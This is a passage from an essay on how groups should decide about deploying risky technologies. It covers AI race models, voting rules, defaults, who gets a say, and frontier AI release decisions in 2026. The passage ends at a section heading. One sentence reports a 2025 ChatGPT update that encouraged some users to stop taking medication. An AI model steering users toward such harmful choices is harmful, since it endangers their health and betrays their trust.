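| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

Information makes the race more dangerous because teams can tell when taking a risk would benefit them. A team that knows it is weak can compensate by cutting safety. If all the teams' skills are public, the leader cuts safety when the second team is close behind. Reducing enmity makes the race much safer. With five teams that don't know any team's skill, including their own, halving *e* lowers the risk from 60% to 20%.

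Adding teams can make the race slightly safer if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. For example, with *μ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

The result about information has not held up well as a general rule. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) reports later work which found that publishing capabilities usually lowers the risk, except in a very hostile race where a team can almost guarantee victory by cutting corners. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its progress until it deploys a model can build a large lead before its rival responds.

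The models differ mainly in what teams can do with the information. In the 2013 model each team chooses its safety level once, so knowing a rival's strength only helps it decide whether to gamble. In a continuing race, firms can also use what they learn to respond if a rival speeds up, and the prospect of that response may deter the rival from doing so. Openness is therefore more likely to help when developers can still change course than in a final sprint.

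### How to tell which mechanism is at work among AI developers

If a company deploys a model that others consider too dangerous, it may be more optimistic than they are, or it may be afraid of falling behind. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know what developers believe and how they react to each other.

If the curse is at work, the developers that go ahead should be the ones with the lowest honest estimates of the danger. They would go ahead even with no rival close behind, and convincing new evidence of harm should change their minds. An open-weight release would be a fairly clear example if the developer earned nothing from it and no competitor was about to do the same.

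In a race, developers with the same estimates would all go ahead. They would shorten their safety tests when a rival was about to launch, and lengthen them when they could confirm that the rival had slowed down. Researchers could look for this by comparing the planned and actual length of each company's tests with its competitors' launch dates. Staff could also record confidential risk estimates before each release, so that researchers could see whether the company went ahead despite its staff's fears.

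Public statements are weaker evidence, and they are currently mixed. Amodei and Musk have put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero". If these statements are sincere, AI leaders disagree enough for the curse to operate. But in September 2026 Altman and Musk supported Amodei's call to slow development, as leaders in an assurance game might. A company in a prisoner's dilemma might say the same, because it would gain most if its rivals slowed down and it did not.

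Even a confidential estimate of the risk may be influenced by the race, since people whose company has to keep up have a reason to believe that the risk is small. Fear of a rival can also change what a well-meaning person thinks is right. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off an enormous explosion, and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told his colleagues. Bostrom et al. say this triggered Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after deciding he had overestimated the German threat.

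## How many must agree, and what happens if nobody decides

Actors who could each deploy a technology alone can avoid the unilateralist's curse by deciding together. They then need a decision rule that sets how many of them, or which of them, must agree before anyone deploys it. They also need to settle what happens if too few agree.

### Five actors and five rules

The five actors from the earlier example judge a technology separately, each with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. Each has a 16% chance of wrongly approving a technology whose true value is −1 and an 84% chance of rightly approving one whose true value is +1. The table shows how often the technology goes ahead, depending on how many actors must approve it.

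| Approvals needed | Goes ahead if true value is −1 | Goes ahead if true value is +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (any one may act) | 58% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 18% | 99.7% |
| 3 (majority) | 3% | 97% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 82% |
| 5 (unanimity) | 0.01% | 42% |

A majority approves a bad technology about 3% of the time and blocks a good one about as often. A unanimity rule almost never lets a bad technology through, but it blocks a good one more than half the time because every actor has a veto. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have a veto over most of its decisions. Bostrom and colleagues mention that the Soviet Union often used its veto in the early years to keep new members out of the UN, and that some vetoes may reflect honest disagreement about the common good as well as national interest.

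The best rule depends on how bad each mistake is. Raising the requirement from three approvals to four changes the outcome only when exactly three actors approve, which happens 15% of the time with the good technology and 2.8% with the bad one. If good and bad technologies are equally common, the group should require a fourth approval once launching a bad technology is more than about five times as bad as refusing a good one. By the same reasoning, it should require a fifth only when launching a bad technology is about 150 times as bad.

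These figures assume that actors err independently, but actors often read the same studies and trust the same experts. Each cell in the next table lists the figure for the bad technology first, then the figure for the good one.

| Rule | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 58% / over 99.9% | 41% / 98.5% | 16% / 84% |
| Majority | 3% / 97% | 11% / 89% | 16% / 84% |
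| Unanimity | 0.01% / 42% | 1.5% / 59% | 16% / 84% |

Shared errors make it safer to let any one actor go ahead, but they weaken the protection of voting. When the correlation between actors' errors is 0.5, requiring unanimity lets the bad technology through about 150 times as often as when errors are independent, though it also blocks the good one less often.

Adding voters does not help much when their errors are correlated. If their errors are independent, 21 voters deciding by majority would launch the bad technology only about 0.01% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance never falls below about 8%, however many people vote. A few members with different evidence therefore help a group more than many members with the same evidence. For example, five review boards that all rely on a developer's own test results are not much better than one.

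Complete agreement can even be a warning sign. *When Consensus Acquits* discusses the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if all the judges voted to convict. This makes sense if somebody may have bribed or intimidated the judges, because a compromised court is more likely than an honest one to be unanimous.

### Voters who think about the other voters

The tables also assume that people vote according to their own estimates, but a unanimity rule may give them a reason not to. One member's vote matters only if all the others approve, and a member with mild doubts may take the other four approvals as strong evidence that the doubts are mistaken. If everyone reasons like this, the group can approve something that several members privately thought was bad. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that, for this reason, a jury that must be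 unanimous may often convict the innocent and acquit the guilty, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person.

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) supports part of this theory. Groups of three or six people faced a similar choice, and under unanimity many members voted for the equivalent of a conviction although their private information pointed to innocence. But contrary to the theory, the groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule.

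The same reasoning makes people who can act alone more cautious. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* considers scientists who must each decide whether to write a paper that could be dangerous. A scientist who wants to write it should allow for what the others' silence would imply, as Bostrom and colleagues advised. But if the others are staying silent for the same reason, as they may be, the scientist can learn nothing from it. The solution is for each scientist who favours the paper to write it only some of the time.

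For example, suppose there are 15 scientists, each right 75% of the time, and good and harmful papers are equally common. If they all follow their own judgement, the chance that somebody writes a given harmful paper is about 99%. If they reason as described, each one who favours the paper should write it with a probability of about 15%, and that chance falls to about 43%. A majority vote reduces it much further, to about 2%.

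### The cost of being outvoted and the cost of agreeing

In these examples, people want the same thing and differ only in their estimates. People also disagree about a technology because it would help some of them and hurt others. The economists Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, asked what decision rule a person should want in that situation.

Buchanan and Tullock weighed two kinds of costs. The first, which they called external costs, are what a person may lose from decisions that others make without their consent. These costs fall as more people must agree, and they are zero under unanimity because anyone can refuse a harmful proposal. The second are the time and effort needed to reach agreement, which rise with the number who must agree. The best rule is the one that minimizes the sum of the two.

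To show why requiring too few approvals is harmful, they imagined a town in which any resident may order street repairs at all taxpayers' expense. Each resident compares the full benefit of a smoother street with a small share of the bill, so the town spends far too much on roads. The town would do better to let only a single commissioner order repairs.

Bargaining gets harder as a rule approaches unanimity. If a proposal needs only half the group, the others can replace a member who demands too much, but if it needs everyone, any member can hold out for most of the gain. Buchanan and Tullock counted the worthwhile agreements that people never reach as part of the cost of bargaining. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter of the same book, they observed that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if bargaining were the only cost.

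A group should therefore use different rules for different decisions. Buchanan and Tullock gave the example of towns where nearly all the neighbours had to consent before the town changed the permitted use of a plot of land, because the change could badly damage their property. A technology that could destroy people's livelihoods, or kill them, would call for at least as much agreement.

They also thought 51% was hardly better than 49%, but a simple majority is the smallest requirement that prevents contradictory decisions. If 49% were enough, one group could approve a technology and another could ban it on the same day.

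Buchanan and Tullock's argument depends on people choosing the rule before they know which side they will be on. They acknowledged that it does not work well where one group is already dominant and expects to remain dominant. A company with a model ready for release already knows which rule it would prefer, so people who want a fair rule have a reason to agree on it before anyone has a product to defend.

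### Weitzman's voting rule for solar geoengineering

Some choices about technology are about how much of it to use. One example is solar geoengineering, which means spraying particles to cool the planet. The economist Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, cited a rough estimate that this would cost eight billion dollars a year, which many countries could afford alone. A hot country might want a large dose, while a cold one might want none. Without rules, the country that wanted the largest dose would impose it on everybody, since the others could not easily undo it. Weitzman called this the "free-driver" problem, in contrast to free riders, who leave others to pay for something useful.

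He proposed that countries vote on the dose, with different requirements for raising and lowering it. If too much cooling is three times as harmful as an equal shortfall, raising the dose should require at least three-quarters of the votes, and lowering it at least one-quarter. He proved that, under his assumptions, the dose that no such vote would change also does the least total harm.

Suppose five countries with equal populations want doses of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 10. Each unit above the dose a country wants harms it by 3, and each unit below harms it by 1.

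| Dose | How countries might arrive at it | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody may use it | 17 |
| 1 | Weitzman's rule | 16 |
| 2 | Simple majority | 19 |
| 10 | Any country may act alone | 99 |

Starting from zero, four of the five countries would vote to raise the dose to 1, which is enough to pass. Only three would vote to raise it further, so it would stay at 1. If the dose were already 4, the three countries that wanted less could lower it under Weitzman's rule, but a rule requiring three-quarters for any change would leave it at 4. Weitzman's rule therefore leads to the same dose wherever the countries start, whereas a supermajority requirement usually protects whatever is already in place.

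Countries can lower the dose of particles only because their cooling effect wears off. After the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo put similar particles into the atmosphere, the Earth was about half a degree cooler for a year or two, then soon returned to its earlier temperature. A quarter of the voters could not withdraw an open-weight model after its release, so for technologies of that kind, only the requirement for going ahead would have any effect.

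Weitzman's result needs strong assumptions, as he admitted. In his model, every country thinks too high a dose is worse than too low a dose, by the same ratio. A country that expects to be flooded might disagree. The country that wants a dose of 10 also has little reason to join an arrangement that gives it 1, and Weitzman had no good explanation for why it would. He did point out one advantage over cutting greenhouse gases. The particles are so cheap that countries would not first have to agree on who pays.

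### The default is a choice

The effect of a unanimity rule depends largely on the default, meaning what happens to the technology if the group makes no decision. If the five actors must all agree before a technology goes ahead, the bad one is deployed about 0.01% of the time. If a technology goes ahead unless all five agree to stop it, that figure rises to 58%, the same as if any one of them could act alone, so requiring consensus for a ban brings back the unilateralist's curse.

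American drug law shows how much the default can matter. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative, in the United States. Under a 1938 law, it could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, had doubts about the safety data but no proof of harm. She kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. By the end of 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected about 10,000 children worldwide. A less persistent reviewer could have let thalidomide onto the American market by doing nothing. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that companies could sell a new drug only after the FDA approved it.

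Supporters of the precautionary principle want caution to be the default when a technology might do serious harm. Many versions are modest. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, for example, governments agreed only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

The strongest version is stricter but covers fewer technologies. If a technology could do catastrophic, irreversible damage to people who cannot avoid it, whoever wants to deploy it must first show that the risk is acceptably low. A society that wrongly waits can usually deploy the technology later, but later gains can't make up for such a catastrophe. The developer also knows the technology best and expects to profit from it, so it is fair for the developer to pay for the tests.

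The opposite default is permissionless innovation, which the policy writer Adam Thierer defended in a 2014 book of that name. He argued that people should generally be free to experiment with new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they would cause serious harm. The best argument for this is that nobody can foresee most good uses. Tim Berners-Lee did not have to persuade a regulator that the World Wide Web would be useful before he put it on the internet, and he could hardly have described what people now do with it. People who would benefit from a product that does not exist yet do not know to campaign for it. Officials also take more blame for approving a harmful product than for keeping out a useful one, so a system of permissions tends to be too cautious. Courts and later laws can deal with the harms that appear.

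The main objection to precaution is that delay also harms people. If a drug would save 5,000 lives a year, keeping it off the market for two years leads to 10,000 deaths, although nobody can say which people the drug would have saved. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that a strong precautionary principle rules out every option, including doing nothing, because each carries some risk of serious harm.

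This argument is powerful against applying precaution to everything, but much weaker against the narrow version. People can compare the deaths from a bad drug with the deaths from a delayed one, and courts and regulators can still correct either mistake. They could not do so after a catastrophe that destroyed their society. The narrow version becomes hard to apply when the new technology might itself prevent a catastrophe, as a vaccine might in a pandemic. The group then has to compare two large risks and cannot rely on a default.

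Permissionless innovation has the opposite weakness. It works well when harms appear early and people can still withdraw the technology, but Collingridge argued that they often can't. A reasonable approach is to let people try anything small and reversible without permission and to require permission before an irreversible step, though someone must still decide which steps are irreversible.

Groups can also make permission depend on results. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) treats whether to use AI for a given purpose at all as the first collective decision. Before development starts, people could agree on the tests that a finished system must pass. Suppose five groups would accept error rates of at most 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 20%. The average is 6%, and the last group could raise it by asking for 50%. The median stays at 3% however high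 the last group's request is, so that group gains nothing by exaggerating. Weitzman's rule works in a similar way, but picks a point lower down the list than the middle. Bachmann and colleagues recognise that people may still disagree about whether the finished system has passed.

### Agreeing on the reasons but not on the decision

Suppose three judges must make that final decision. They agree that they should deploy the system if it is both safe enough and useful enough, and otherwise refuse it.

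| | Is it safe enough? | Is it useful enough? | Deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose three judges agree that a system should be deployed if it is both safe enough and useful enough. Two think it is safe enough, two think it is useful enough, and two oppose deploying it. The majority's judgements are then inconsistent, even though each judge's are consistent. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) studies this problem, known as the discursive dilemma. *Judgment Aggregation* (Mongin, 2018) explains that the usual theory of voting cannot account for it, because that theory covers people's preferences between options but not how their judgements are connected.

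The judges could vote only on the two premises and accept the conclusion that follows, but they would then deploy a system that two of them think they should refuse. They could instead vote only on deployment and refuse it, but then they could not give the developer a reason that most of them accept. Lacking such a reason is awkward for a deliberate decision, which should rest on stated reasons that people can check later.

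The two methods also lead to mistakes at different rates. Suppose each judge is right about each premise 80% of the time, independently. If the system is safe and useful, the judges approve it 80% of the time when they vote on the premises and 70% of the time when they vote on deployment. If it is safe but not useful, the figures are 9% and 7%. Voting on deployment is more cautious, so it suits cases where a wrong launch would be much worse than a wrong refusal.

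A judge can also manipulate a vote on the premises. Judge B thinks the system is safe but does not want to deploy it. B can reverse the majority's verdict on that premise, and so block the system, by claiming it is unsafe. B has no reason to lie if the judges vote only on deployment.

No method of counting votes solves this problem in general. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can always give a group complete and consistent answers if it lets members hold any consistent opinions, counts all members equally, and settles every question in the same way, using only the votes on that question. The judges have to give up one of these conditions. If they vote on the premises, they give up the last one, because the answer about deployment then follows from the other two answers. They should choose a method before they vote, because in the example a chair who could choose afterwards would decide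 the outcome alone.

Something close to this happened in August 2023, when an FDA advisory panel considered a Medtronic device that treats high blood pressure by damaging nerves near the kidneys. According to Medtech Insight, such panels vote on whether a device is safe, whether it is effective, and whether its benefits outweigh its risks. Cardiac Interventions Today's *FDA Advisory Panel Split on Medtronic’s Symplicity Spyral Renal Denervation* (2023) reports that the panel voted 13 to 0 that the device was safe and 7 to 6 that it was effective. On the last question it split 6 to 6 with one abstention, and the chair broke the tie against the device. The match is not exact, because a member could consistently think a device is safe and slightly effective but not worth its risks. The votes were only advisory, and the FDA approved the device that November.

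## Who has a right to take part in the decision

A rule such as "three of the five must approve" works only once somebody has settled who the five are. Weitzman gave votes to countries, while Bostrom and colleagues counted the actors able to go ahead. Political theorists call the question of who gets a vote the boundary problem. Arrhenius's *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* gives the example of a Stockholm referendum on congestion charges in which only the city's residents could vote, although many people commuted in from the suburbs. A group can't settle who gets a vote by voting, because someone would first have to decide who votes on that question, and so on without end.

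People claim a say over a technology on at least six grounds: it affects them, they must obey the resulting rules, they bear the risk, they understand it, they own it, and they hold elected office. These grounds often favour different people. With a new reactor, for example, the neighbours bear most of the risk, the engineers have the knowledge, a company owns the design and a minister holds the office.

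### The all-affected principle

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The idea goes back at least to Justinian's code of Roman law, and the political scientist Robert Dahl revived it for modern democracies, applying it to governments. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, report that many theorists now extend it to companies, charities and even individuals. The strict version gives a say to all *and only* those affected, so it also excludes everyone who is unaffected.

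It is difficult to say who counts as "affected" by a decision. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether the decision must actually, probably or only possibly affect someone's interests for that person to have a say. Suppose a county may build a waste incinerator in the north, in the south, or not at all. If only people whom the decision actually affects may vote, northerners qualify if the county picks the north but perhaps not if it picks the south, so the county would have to make the decision before it could list the voters.

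The philosopher Robert Goodin avoids this circle by including everyone whom the decision might affect. A person gets a say if at least two of the options would affect their interests differently. Northerners and southerners both qualify, and if someone proposes shipping the waste abroad, the people of the receiving country do too. Goodin accepts that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. This is consistent, but nobody knows how to run such elections. Counting only probable effects would shorten the list, but whoever estimated the probabilities would largely control who votes.

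Dahl thought the principle was probably the best available, but he had doubts about it. It seems to give more influence to people with more at stake, which might mean extra votes for those who pay more tax. He also repeated a friend's half-serious remark that Latin Americans should vote in US elections, since the results affect them so much.

Future people cannot vote, and at best someone alive today can speak for them. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, argues that we cannot affect people who live several generations from now, so the all-affected principle does not require us to include them. One argument for this view is that a large decision changes who has children and when, so none of the people alive in 2200 would have existed if we had chosen otherwise. Even if that is right, a decision that made life in 2200 miserable would be a bad one, and present voters would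 have to take this into account without hearing objections from the people living then.

The main rival to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to everyone who must obey the decision. It fits national elections better, but it gives no say to someone who breathes the smoke from a factory across the border. It is also unclear who counts as subject to a law. Graubünden's ban on cars applied to any foreigner who drove in, which might make every motorist in Europe a subject. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find problems even in the most credible version of the principle. Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, lists a third option, the affinity principle, which favours people who share national, social or cultural ties.

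Arrhenius distinguishes between democracy as an ideal and democracy as a method of deciding. A principle may be useless for drawing up a list of voters and still help people compare procedures. Fung and Gray describe a modest use of this kind, in which the all-affected principle works as a tripwire. If a decision harms people who had no influence over it, that is a reason to investigate.

### The Florida Keys vote

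In 2016 the British company Oxitec wanted to release genetically modified male mosquitoes in a trial in Key Haven, a community of about 1,000 homes in the Florida Keys. The males would mate with wild females of the species that spreads Zika and dengue, and their offspring would die young. That November, Key Haven and Monroe County, which includes it, held separate non-binding votes on the trial. WLRN (2016) reported that Key Haven rejected it by 65% to 35% and the county approved it by 58% to 42%. There were 643 voters in Key Haven and about 40,500 in the county, according to Science & Enterprise's *Florida Voters Give Split Decision on GM Mosquitoes* (2016).

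| Ground | Whom it favours | Their position in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Being affected | Anyone in the county who might catch the diseases | 58% in favour |
| Being subject to the rules | The county's voters | 58% in favour |
| Bearing the risk of the trial | Key Haven | 65% against |
| Knowledge | The FDA and independent scientists | FDA found no significant environmental impact; some scientists objected |
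| Ownership | Oxitec | In favour |
| Elected office | The five members of the mosquito control board | 3–2 in favour, at another site |

Giving Key Haven residents' votes somewhat more weight would not have changed the county's result. Each would have had to count about 34 times as much as anyone else's, so the real choice was whether to give the residents a veto.

Scientific American reported that most of the board's members had said they would follow the public vote, without foreseeing that the county and Key Haven would vote separately. The board voted three to two to approve a contract with Oxitec and looked for a different site, according to Gov1's *Florida Voters Move GMO Mosquitoes Trial, Zika Solve Forward*. KFF Health News' *Genetically Engineered Mosquitoes Split A Straw-Poll Vote In The Florida Keys* (2016) quotes the board's chairman, Phil Goodman, as satisfied with the county's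 vote. He thought Key Haven's voters had received bad information about safety.

The release took another five years. Responsibility for approving it passed from the FDA to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and Oxitec applied again with a new version of the mosquito. *Paradise altered* (White, 2021) reports that in 2019 the EPA received 31,174 comments against the release and 56 in favour. These counts do not measure opinion in the Keys, because people who object are more likely to write in, and they could do so from anywhere. The EPA approved the trial in May 2020, and the board agreed by four votes to one that August. Science News' *Genetically modified mosquitoes have been OK’d for a first U.S. test flight* (2020) reports that the county had by then recorded 47 cases of dengue that year, its first surge in almost a decade. The Florida Keys Mosquito Control District's *Oxitec Mosquito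 Trial* records that the releases ended in the summer of 2024, which left the EPA to decide whether Oxitec could sell the mosquitoes as a registered product.

In at least one season, the Florida Keys Mosquito Control District and Oxitec placed the release boxes on the land of residents who had volunteered, but mosquitoes do not stay on a volunteer's land. Mara Daly, a Key Largo resident, complained to White that Oxitec was using her family's blood for a trial without her consent. Oxitec answered that it released only males, which don't bite.

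Each participant in a medical trial can refuse to take part, but if each resident could refuse a mosquito release, any one of them could block protection for everyone else. Consent therefore has to come from a group, and the dispute is about which group. The board in effect let the county decide whether to hold the trial and let Key Haven decline to host it. That was a fair compromise, but it worked only because the board could hold the trial elsewhere.

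Goodman's remark about bad information raises the question of how much weight knowledge should carry. *Public engagement pathways for emerging GM insect technologies* criticises the European Food Safety Authority and similar bodies for assuming that they need not consult people without technical expertise. These bodies want technical information, but their documents also contain judgements about values and trade-offs. For example, a biologist can estimate how many modified females will survive, but residents cannot use that estimate alone to decide how much risk they should accept in exchange for less dengue.

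### Harvard's SCoPEx experiment

Solar geoengineering would affect the whole planet, so nobody could avoid its effects by moving it elsewhere. Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, was a plan to release a small quantity of reflective particles from a balloon and study how they behaved. The researchers first wanted to test the balloon's equipment in June 2021 near Kiruna, in northern Sweden. According to the Keutsch Group, the Harvard laboratory in charge, this flight would have carried no particles and no equipment to release them. Although more than 300 balloons flew in the stratosphere in 2019 alone, the team promised not to fly without the approval of an independent advisory committee.

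The Saami Council and several Swedish environmental organisations warned in their *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* that the technology could have catastrophic consequences. They also objected that nobody had consulted Swedish society or the Saami, an indigenous people of northern Europe. The committee recommended suspending the flight until it had consulted the Swedish public, including indigenous people, and the researchers agreed.

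The flight never took place, and Harvard announced the end of the project in March 2024. The objections stopped the test flight, but it is less clear that they ended the project. *An Update on SCoPEx*, by Shaw and Stock, does not give them as the reason. Frank Keutsch, who led the research, said it was time to focus on other work, according to Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down*.

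If the decision was only about one balloon, the Saami Council had little more claim to a say in it than in any other balloon launch from Kiruna. Its objection makes more sense if the flight was a step towards a technology that people might later find hard to refuse, a concern similar to Collingridge's. But a decision about whether to develop solar geoengineering affects everyone on Earth, including people in hot countries who might want the cooling, and nobody had asked them either. Sikina Jinnah, who co-chaired the committee, told UC Santa Cruz (2024) that the people who had contributed least to climate change would suffer most from it, which she thought created a moral responsibility to consider the technology. The Saami therefore had a good claim to a hearing before anyone chose the site, but a weaker claim to decide for the rest of the world.

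The committee also had power only over researchers who agreed to listen to it. In 2022 a start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons filled with sulphur dioxide in Mexico, and stopped there only after the government said it would prohibit geoengineering. A voluntary procedure like the committee's restrains careful people more than others. Members of the Harvard committee argue in *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* that standardised or centralised rules, set in advance, could reduce such tensions.

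### Do AI developers have a right to decide alone?

An AI developer that releases a model can also affect people everywhere, and it usually hasn't promised to obey any committee. The Collective Intelligence Project's *We should all get to decide what to do about AI* identifies only a few groups with real power over the direction of AI: the laboratories, their chip and computing suppliers, their investors, and policymakers.

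Developers can claim the right to decide because they understand their models better than anyone else and because they own them. Ownership is a strong reason to let a company keep a model private or stop selling it, but a much weaker reason to let it endanger other people. For example, the company that wanted to sell thalidomide in the United States did not have a right to do so just because it owned stocks of the drug. Developers' expertise entitles them to be heard on how likely a disaster is, but outsiders need to check what they say because developers also profit from the release.

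The democratic objection is that a few companies are exposing everyone to a risk without asking them. If deploying a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everybody, each person's risk would be close to an American's risk of dying on the roads in a year, which most people live with. Across eight billion people, that would amount to 800,000 expected deaths. But road users benefit from the roads, legislatures set the rules of driving, and no crash kills everyone. Amodei's and Musk's estimates of the chance of a disaster from AI are also at least a thousand times higher than in this example.

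It is reasonable to demand that people have a say in the rules under which others may put them at risk. Requiring everyone's consent to every risk would be absurd, since drivers would then need permission from each pedestrian they passed. The larger the risk, and the harder it is to avoid or reverse, the more explicit people's agreement should be.

One reply is that elected governments already permit AI. This is a good argument where a legislature has considered the risk and passed a law allowing the release. It is much weaker where the legislature has done nothing, because the developer then benefits from a default that perhaps nobody chose.

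Another reply is that hundreds of millions of people choose to use AI. Their choice is good evidence that they find it useful, but like the purchases of Kahn's hundred consumers, it is not a vote. It also cannot count as consent from people who don't use AI. For example, someone whose bank rejects their loan application based on an AI system's output did not choose that system.

### The proposed "Right to AI"

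Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *The Right to AI*, propose that everyone whom AI affects should have a right to help govern it. People would share control over what the systems are for, what data they use and how much risk is acceptable. This goes further than a right to an explanation or an appeal, which helps an individual after a decision has been made.

Those who think the public should take part in the decision give four reasons. Decisions that affect the public are legitimate only if the public takes part in them. Minorities risk being left out of systems that learn from majority data. A few companies could narrow what people read and believe. And the public produced much of the data that the models learn from. This last argument appeals to ownership, as the developers do in claiming the decision for themselves, but having written some of a model's training data might entitle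 a person to payment without entitling them to a vote on the model's release.

Mushkani and colleagues describe four levels of public control. At the lowest, people are only customers who may fill in a survey. At the second, companies take some advice from the public, and at the third, governments set the rules. At the highest, citizens have authority, for example through citizens' assemblies or jointly owned data. In fields such as medicine, citizens would set the aims and specialists would handle the technical details, which addresses much of the worry that the public knows too little to decide. Critics also fear that local bodies would be parochial or would produce a patchwork of rules. Mushkani and colleagues reply that local control can work within broad national standards.

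Their evidence supports less than they propose. In one of their nine cases, a food charity's donors, volunteers and recipient organisations helped design an algorithm for distributing donations. When researchers tested it on past data, it sent more to poorer communities than the staff had. But the nine projects mostly concern how to build a system or manage its data, and none let the public decide whether to deploy a frontier model. A food charity can list its donors and recipients, but the proposal does not say how to draw up such a list for a model with users all over the world.

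People could instead identify themselves once an AI system has affected them. In April 2025 an update to ChatGPT encouraged some users to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI reversed it about a week later, after complaints spread online. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a permanent system for collecting such reports and acting on patterns in them. Users' relatives or rejected loan applicants could report problems too. Reporting avoids having to guess in advance whom a model will affect, but it comes too late when the harm is irreversible. Whoever runs the reporting system also decides what to do about the reports.

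People can value having a say even when a decision goes against them. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 181 people in which some participants saw the experiences behind other people's views on questions such as the minimum wage. Those participants considered the decisions more legitimate, even though the outcomes went against their stated preferences. But no participant had power over a real policy, and a company could use the same method to make people feel better about a decision it had already made.

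### People outside the countries that build AI

Companies in the United States and China build most frontier models. People elsewhere have a claim to vote on American or Chinese rules for releasing them under the all-affected principle, but not under the all-subjected principle. Their own governments can restrict how people use a model at home, but can't stop a foreign company from developing it or protect their citizens from everyone who might misuse it abroad. Decisions to withhold access also affect foreigners, as when a US order barred foreign nationals from two models in 2026.

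The whole world is unlikely to get a vote on each release. Fung and Gray point out weaker forms of influence, such as a right to speak before a decision or a duty on the deciders to examine its effects on outsiders. They quote the philosopher Carol Gould, who thinks outsiders affected by a decision should have some democratic input, even without fully equal rights to participate. For example, a government reviewing a model before its release could give harm abroad the same weight as harm at home, though it would still be accountable only to its own voters if it made a mistake.

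## Who decided on the release of frontier AI models in 2026

In 2026, AI companies and the US government each decided, at different times, whether the public could use a new frontier model. For much of the year, no published rule established which of them had the final say. A company acting alone imposed the year's first major restriction.

### Anthropic and Claude Mythos Preview

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected partners. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker and so unrepaired, in major operating systems and web browsers. Such discoveries can be used to fix software or to attack it. Anthropic set up an early-access programme, Project Glasswing, so that members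 could repair their software before attackers had a comparable tool.

Anthropic could enforce this choice because it kept the weights on its own computers. It acted before a general release and gave a reason that some outsiders could check, since a software company can confirm whether a reported flaw is real. But Anthropic also chose whom to protect first. Banks in the programme could start repairs before banks outside it, which had no say in the decision.

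The head start was also limited, because at least one other developer was close behind. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) names OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber alongside Mythos as a model that can find and exploit serious flaws by itself.

### Who decides inside the companies

The large developers have written policies for such decisions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes how the company tests models for dangerous abilities and what safeguards the results require. In the 2025 versions, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on deployment. They had to share it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Under those versions, the company was to investigate models' ability to carry out cyberattacks,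 but no set level of that ability made particular safeguards compulsory.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Whether Anthropic pauses therefore depends partly on how close its rivals are, as in the models of racing.

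OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides dangerous abilities into "High" and "Critical". OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model with High abilities, and while it is still developing one with Critical abilities. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the tests and recommends what to do. The company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board can reverse their decision. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but it must disclose this publicly. Google DeepMind's framework likewise leaves approval of risky deployments to a corporate governance body.

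These policies are useful because outsiders can compare what a company does with what it promised. But they are a weak form of group decision, because the people who review a model mostly rely on the same internal tests, and outside testers can advise but not vote. A company can also rewrite its policy when it becomes inconvenient.

### Executive Order 14409

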